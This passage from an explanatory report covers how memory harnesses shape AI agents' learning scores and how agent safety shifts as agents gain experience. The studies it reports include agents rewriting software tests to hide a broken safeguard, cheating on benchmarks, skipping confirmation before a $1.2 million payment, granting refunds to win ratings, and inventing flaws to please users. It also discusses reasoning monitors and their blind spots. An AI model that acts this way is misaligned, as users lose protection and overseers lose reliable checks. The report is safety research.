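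Choosing puzzles that the model had already solved probably exaggerates the fall, since some of those solutions may have been lucky. In ten runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles, accuracy was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten passes, so 20 points is a fairer estimate of the fall.

Another experiment changed only how GPT-5.4 updated its memory.

| Memory update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
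| Add notes, with earlier notes visible | 50.0% |
| Add or delete notes, but never edit them | 64.0% |
| Add notes, with earlier notes hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw attempts | 76.6% |

Zhang's group calls rewriting the most damaging step, but preventing it recovered only 6.8 points of accuracy. Hiding the earlier notes while the model wrote new ones recovered another 20 points, which is good evidence that early conclusions distort later ones. Even then, accuracy stayed 6.6 points below that of the raw attempts, so the first summary had already lost useful information.

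Stronger models had the same problem when they managed their own memory in OpenCode. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still a net gain.

### Where raw histories stop working

Reading a full history takes more computation as the history grows. If each task adds L tokens and the model reads the whole history once per task, it will read L × N(N − 1) / 2 tokens of history over N tasks. With 10,000 tokens per task, that is about 8 million tokens for 40 tasks and 800 million, or about 100 times as many, for 400. Reusing earlier computation can reduce the work, but the history would still be about 4 million tokens long by the last of the 400 tasks. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need summaries for this reason.

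A complete record can also mislead an agent. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, varied how much history agents kept within a task. Agents scored 13.7 points higher with a long but limited history than with a heavily compressed one, and 5.3 points higher than with the full record. With the full record, they sometimes reused numbers they had already replaced.

The advantage of raw records also depends on what the agent has to learn. In *S3Gym* (2026), summaries did better on average in some games, and direct history did better in others. Summaries worked best when a stable rule could capture the experience, and worst when success depended on the exact state of the game.

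Sometimes the advantage comes partly from fresher information. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026), a robot had to use past sightings to find people or objects. It chose the right room first 85.2% of the time with the sighting history and 76.0% with a playbook. A simple program that checked the most recently recorded rooms scored 82.1%. That program updated its records after every room, while the summaries changed only once a night. When the program also updated only once a night, it did no better than one of the two summary methods.

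Raw history is therefore a sensible baseline for any new memory method, at least while it fits in the context. StepLearn suggests that rules can outperform raw history if the harness tests them before relying on them. Newer models may also write better notes, as Epoch AI has reported for its board game.

### What a learning score describes

These experiments kept the model the same and got very different results by changing what the harness stored. A learning score therefore measures the model and harness together. Subtracting the score of a stateless run doesn't isolate the model's contribution, because the harness's memory design affects only the stateful run.

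The harness can also change which model looks best. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 66 configurations. They paired five models with four harnesses on three benchmarks, and added OpenAI's and Anthropic's own coding harnesses. The ranking of models reversed between harnesses, and for four of the five models the best harness depended on the benchmark. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites differences of up to nearly 48 points for a single model.

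The effect isn't always so large. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models on AI research tasks in Claude Code, in their developers' own harnesses and in OpenCode. The models ranked in the same order in each setup, and the harness mainly affected how much their results varied from run to run. But these studies measure task performance, and a harness could matter more in a test of learning, where it controls what the agent remembers.

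One remedy is to test every model in a common, minimal harness, so that outsiders can compare models without wondering whether one developer put more work into its tools. But the same harness may suit some models better than others. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra in the common harness and loses to it in the providers' own harnesses. A minimal harness for measuring learning also has to store something, and the choice between raw history and notes may favour one model. Scores also depend on how the harness connects to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

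The other remedy is to test each model in its provider's best harness and report that result separately. This is closer to what customers use and better shows what the model can do. But it also rewards engineering effort, including work aimed at the benchmark itself. Li and Zhou's team found that a developer's own harness wasn't reliably the best one for its model, so someone has to search for the best one.

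That search can inflate the score. If five harnesses are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Testers can avoid this by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

The common harness is better for comparing models, and the provider's harness is better for choosing a product. A benchmark that can afford to run both should publish both results, as ARC Prize does, and give each harness its own stateless run. If a model improves a lot in only one harness, its developer can claim that the model learns well with that harness, but not that it learns well in general.

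After weight updates, the same model name can refer to several different models. Each of Mirtaheri's GRPO runs started with the same Qwen3.5-9B and ended with a different adapter. A score from such a run therefore measures the combination of the original model, the harness and the training method.

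## Studies of how safety changes as an agent gains experience

Safety test results also apply only to the version of the agent that was tested. Before releasing an agent, a developer checks whether it refuses harmful requests, stays within its permissions and lacks dangerous skills. If the agent learns after release, a few months later its owner may be running a system that nobody has tested.

One reason Epoch AI gives for measuring learning with EBR-bench is that a system that picks up unfamiliar tasks on the job could gain a dangerous capability after release, when a pre-release test can no longer find it. This concern was fairly theoretical in July, when models didn't improve at the benchmark's game, but the best ones now do. Anthropic reports that file-based memory improved Claude Fable 5's performance in Slay the Spire three times more than it improved Opus 4.8's. A test without memory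 would therefore have underestimated Fable 5 more than Opus 4.8.

Experience can make an agent less safe by teaching it new dangerous abilities or by making it more likely to use ones it already had. Epoch AI's argument is about new abilities, but the experiments so far mostly measure changes in habits.

### Safety before and after ordinary work

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents before and after they had learned from ordinary tasks. It studied changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the series of steps the harness follows).

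In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified and summarised useful strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. With the strategies, it carried out 20.6% of the requests, up from 0.6%, and neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter.

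Changing the workflow had a similar effect. An automatic search for a better way to write code produced a workflow that generates three answers and combines them. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step favored detailed answers, which can do more harm when the request is harmful.

The researchers also tracked two small models as they trained themselves for 200 steps on coding problems the models had invented. Tests after every 10 steps showed a gradual decline in safety. A customer-service agent with memory changed much more suddenly. It was stable for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. Each test of this agent had only 10 questions, but the logs support this explanation.

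On average, eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases when they faced a risky task after writing a tool for a similar harmless one. The results table gives no rate for agents that faced the risky task first, so it doesn't show how much the earlier experience contributed to this rate.

### Controls for length and workload

Adding memory also makes the context longer, which might by itself distract a model from its safety training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents stored lessons from harmless tasks and then received harmful tasks. For the control, the researchers removed the lessons and made the standing instructions longer by the same amount. The table shows the share of harmful browser tasks that each agent carried out.

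| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

On average, experience raised the rate by 12.2 points and longer instructions raised it by 1.4, so the content of the lessons caused most of the change. If the benchmark has 100 tasks, as the round percentages suggest, Claude's 5-point rise could be noise by itself, but the rate rose for all five models.

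Some of the increase in unsafe responses came from greater competence. The researchers examined cases in a simulated household where experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, the lessons had mainly taught the agent the correct output format, which let it complete a task it would otherwise have failed. Such an agent has become more capable without becoming less cautious, so a safety test should report changes in capability and caution separately.

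Zhao and colleagues repeated their tests every 20 steps. Unsafe behaviour rose early and stayed high in runs of up to 800 steps. Storing examples of refusals limited the rise, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

An agent's work can also become riskier over time. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, tested email assistants on a mailbox from the energy company Enron. As the emails became more sensitive, violations accumulated whether or not the assistants had memory. To separate the effect of memory from that of the more sensitive emails, the researchers stopped after every 200 interactions, saved a read-only copy of the memory and ran the same 40 test requests with each copy.

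The researchers tested eight memory designs in a simulated medical practice and a simulated university registrar's office, each with about 4,000 interactions. For designs that searched widely through past interactions, violations due to memory reached 30% to 50% of test requests. The rate mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that kept only recent material. The upward trend largely remained when the researchers shuffled the interactions, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order.

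These rates come from requests chosen because at least one design had failed on them in a pilot. A random set of requests showed the same trend at lower rates. The measure also counts only cases in which the agent failed with memory but behaved safely without it. It leaves out cases in which memory prevented a violation, so it can't show memory's net effect on safety.

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of personal assistants, one that could revise its own instructions, memory or tools and one that couldn't. The learning assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the others failed none, but the researchers had searched for such cases by rewriting tasks until only the learning assistant failed.

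Across all the task versions tried during that search, the learning agents failed 32% of 3,435 attempts and their partners failed 24%. Only the learning agent failed in 514 cases, and only its partner failed in 242, so learning was associated with about twice as many new failures as avoided ones. Because the search was meant to find harm, even the 8-point difference may be too large. In the 720 selected tests, learning also raised the share of tasks completed from 35.7% to 47.2%, which is why people would want such agents despite the risk.

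### Notes from harmless jobs

Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one experiment, a user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation during small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the agent wrote itself a note about this. In a new session, it faced a simulated task with much higher stakes, such as sending a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

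Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check in fewer than 1% of episodes. With their own notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of episodes and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The rates were lower when the models had raw transcripts of the same chores, ranging from 10% to 60% across the two models. Keeping the full record was therefore safer than keeping notes in this experiment, and in the memory experiments it also often helped agents learn more.

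In another experiment, agents first made legitimate repairs to outdated software tests. They were then given 50 cases in which a safeguard was broken and the test correctly detected the fault. In 82% of episodes, Claude Sonnet 5 with notes from ten repair sessions changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault. The rate was 3% without memory and 1% with raw transcripts.

More capable models weren't consistently safer. On a coding benchmark that an agent can pass only by cheating, notes from the repair sessions raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's barely changed (18% to 19%). But notes misled Fable 5 on another task. After users had complained that earlier feedback was too soft, it claimed to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without memory.

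Liang and colleagues designed the later tasks so that the earlier lesson would be wrong, so the results show how badly an agent can misapply its experience but don't measure how often it does so in normal use.

Updating a model's weights during use carries a similar risk. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports that training several open-weight models on only the user's prompt raised the average success rate of attacks from 4% to 17%.

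### How developers test agents with lasting memory

On 29 September, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that have their own computers, do recurring work and follow up by email and Slack. An appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests of dots, most of which measure an agent's behavior at a single point in time.

In one group of tests, Astra had a time budget of between four minutes and one year on a simulated clock, and could choose to wait. It persisted with an action after a warning in 17.2% of runs with the shortest budget and 15.0% with the longest. But a one-year budget isn't the same as a year of experience, and OpenAI notes that Astra spent less simulated time on tasks in the one-year setting.

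Another test exposed dots to 500 emails per run, 166 of them attacks. No attack succeeded in any of the 100 runs, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of runs with a successful attack is about 3% under these conditions.

The test closest to following an agent over time uses a chain of tasks in one persistent environment. The dot completes an initial task, five or ten related tasks and a final task, while its permissions often change without an explicit announcement. OpenAI found no severe violations but flagged moderate ones, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, in 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks and 19.7% with ten.

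A longer chain also gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. If every task carried the same independent risk, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would become about 14% over twelve. The remaining five or six percentage points could come from accumulated experience or noise. Resetting the dot before the final task would help distinguish the two, but OpenAI doesn't report such a comparison. OpenAI calls its tests of open-ended work in changing environments preliminary and expects to expand them.

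OpenAI also monitors dots in use for signs of misaligned behaviour. This follows the agents over time, but it covers only the situations that happen to arise, so it can't replace repeating a fixed test.

Letta, a company that develops agents with lasting memory, gives a model a prepared state and memory in each test scenario. It runs the scenarios with and without its product's standing instructions, six times per model for each of 17 principles. Preparing the memories makes it easy to test many different ones, but the method would miss errors that agents make when writing their own. One such error was common in the experiment on confirmation, where Liang and colleagues judged 93% of 599 notes to be broader than the user's instruction.

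### What a repeated safety test would need

A tester should start by saving the original agent and fixing the test tasks, the measures and the experience the agent may use. *DelegateEval* (2026) recommends these steps for measuring learning, and they suit measuring safety equally well. After set amounts of experience, the tester runs the same tests with a copy of the agent's memory, so that the tests don't become part of the agent's experience, and repeats them on a copy of the agent with its memory reset.

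Suppose an agent violates a rule in 2% of tests at release. After 200 tasks, it violates the rule in 9% of tests with its memory intact and 5% with its memory reset. Memory accounts for 4 points of the rise. The other 3 must have another cause, perhaps an update to the underlying model. Without the reset comparison, the tester would attribute all 7 points to memory.

In this example, a 4-point difference reaches the usual threshold for significance only with about 310 independent tests in each condition, far more than the 10 questions in the customer-service experiment or the 40 requests in the office simulations. The tester should also use several agents with different histories, because a single event, like the refund, can change an agent's behaviour. They should test for dangerous capabilities at the same points, with memory switched on, because the studies of unsafe habits don't address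 Epoch AI's original concern.

The first repeat should come early. In the experiment with broken safeguards, notes from one repair session were enough for Sonnet 5 to hide the fault in 54% of episodes. Later repeats can be further apart if the results are stable.

A fixed testing schedule can still miss a sudden change. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, combines scheduled reviews with retests after particular events, and doesn't require every test to run continuously. Software releases are an obvious reason to retest, but retesting only then isn't enough, since *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a deployed agent whose performance also changed when no release was recorded.

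It would be sensible to retest an agent whenever it gets a new model, permission, reusable tool or note that states a standing rule, and after a fixed number of tasks even without such a change. Reading an agent's notes isn't enough to tell whether it is still safe, because Liang and colleagues found that a note's breadth didn't consistently predict unsafe actions.

### The case for erasable memory

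An agent with frozen weights and erasable memory has a safety advantage over a retrained model. Its owner can read its notes, delete a bad one, or erase them all and return the agent to the state the developer tested. Damage to weights is harder to repair selectively. Shao and colleagues gave one self-trained model extra safety training, which raised its safety score from 59.5% to 62.75% but didn't restore the original level. A developer who kept an earlier set of weights can go back to it, but loses everything the model has learned since.

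Inspection works less well than this argument suggests. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning, and it caught 71% of harmful outputs while wrongly flagging 10% of safe ones. It caught only 55% when the agent had changed its tools, because the fault could be inside a program that the agent called without mentioning any risk. Resetting also removes useful lessons and doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If an agent has rewritten a test to hide a security fault, deleting the agent's notes leaves the fault hidden.

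One advantage of retraining a model for all customers is that the developer has only one new model to test. If a million customers have agents with separate memories, there are a million different agents. No developer can test them all, but it could test agents with a sample of long histories before each release and let customers run a short set of safety tests on their own agents.
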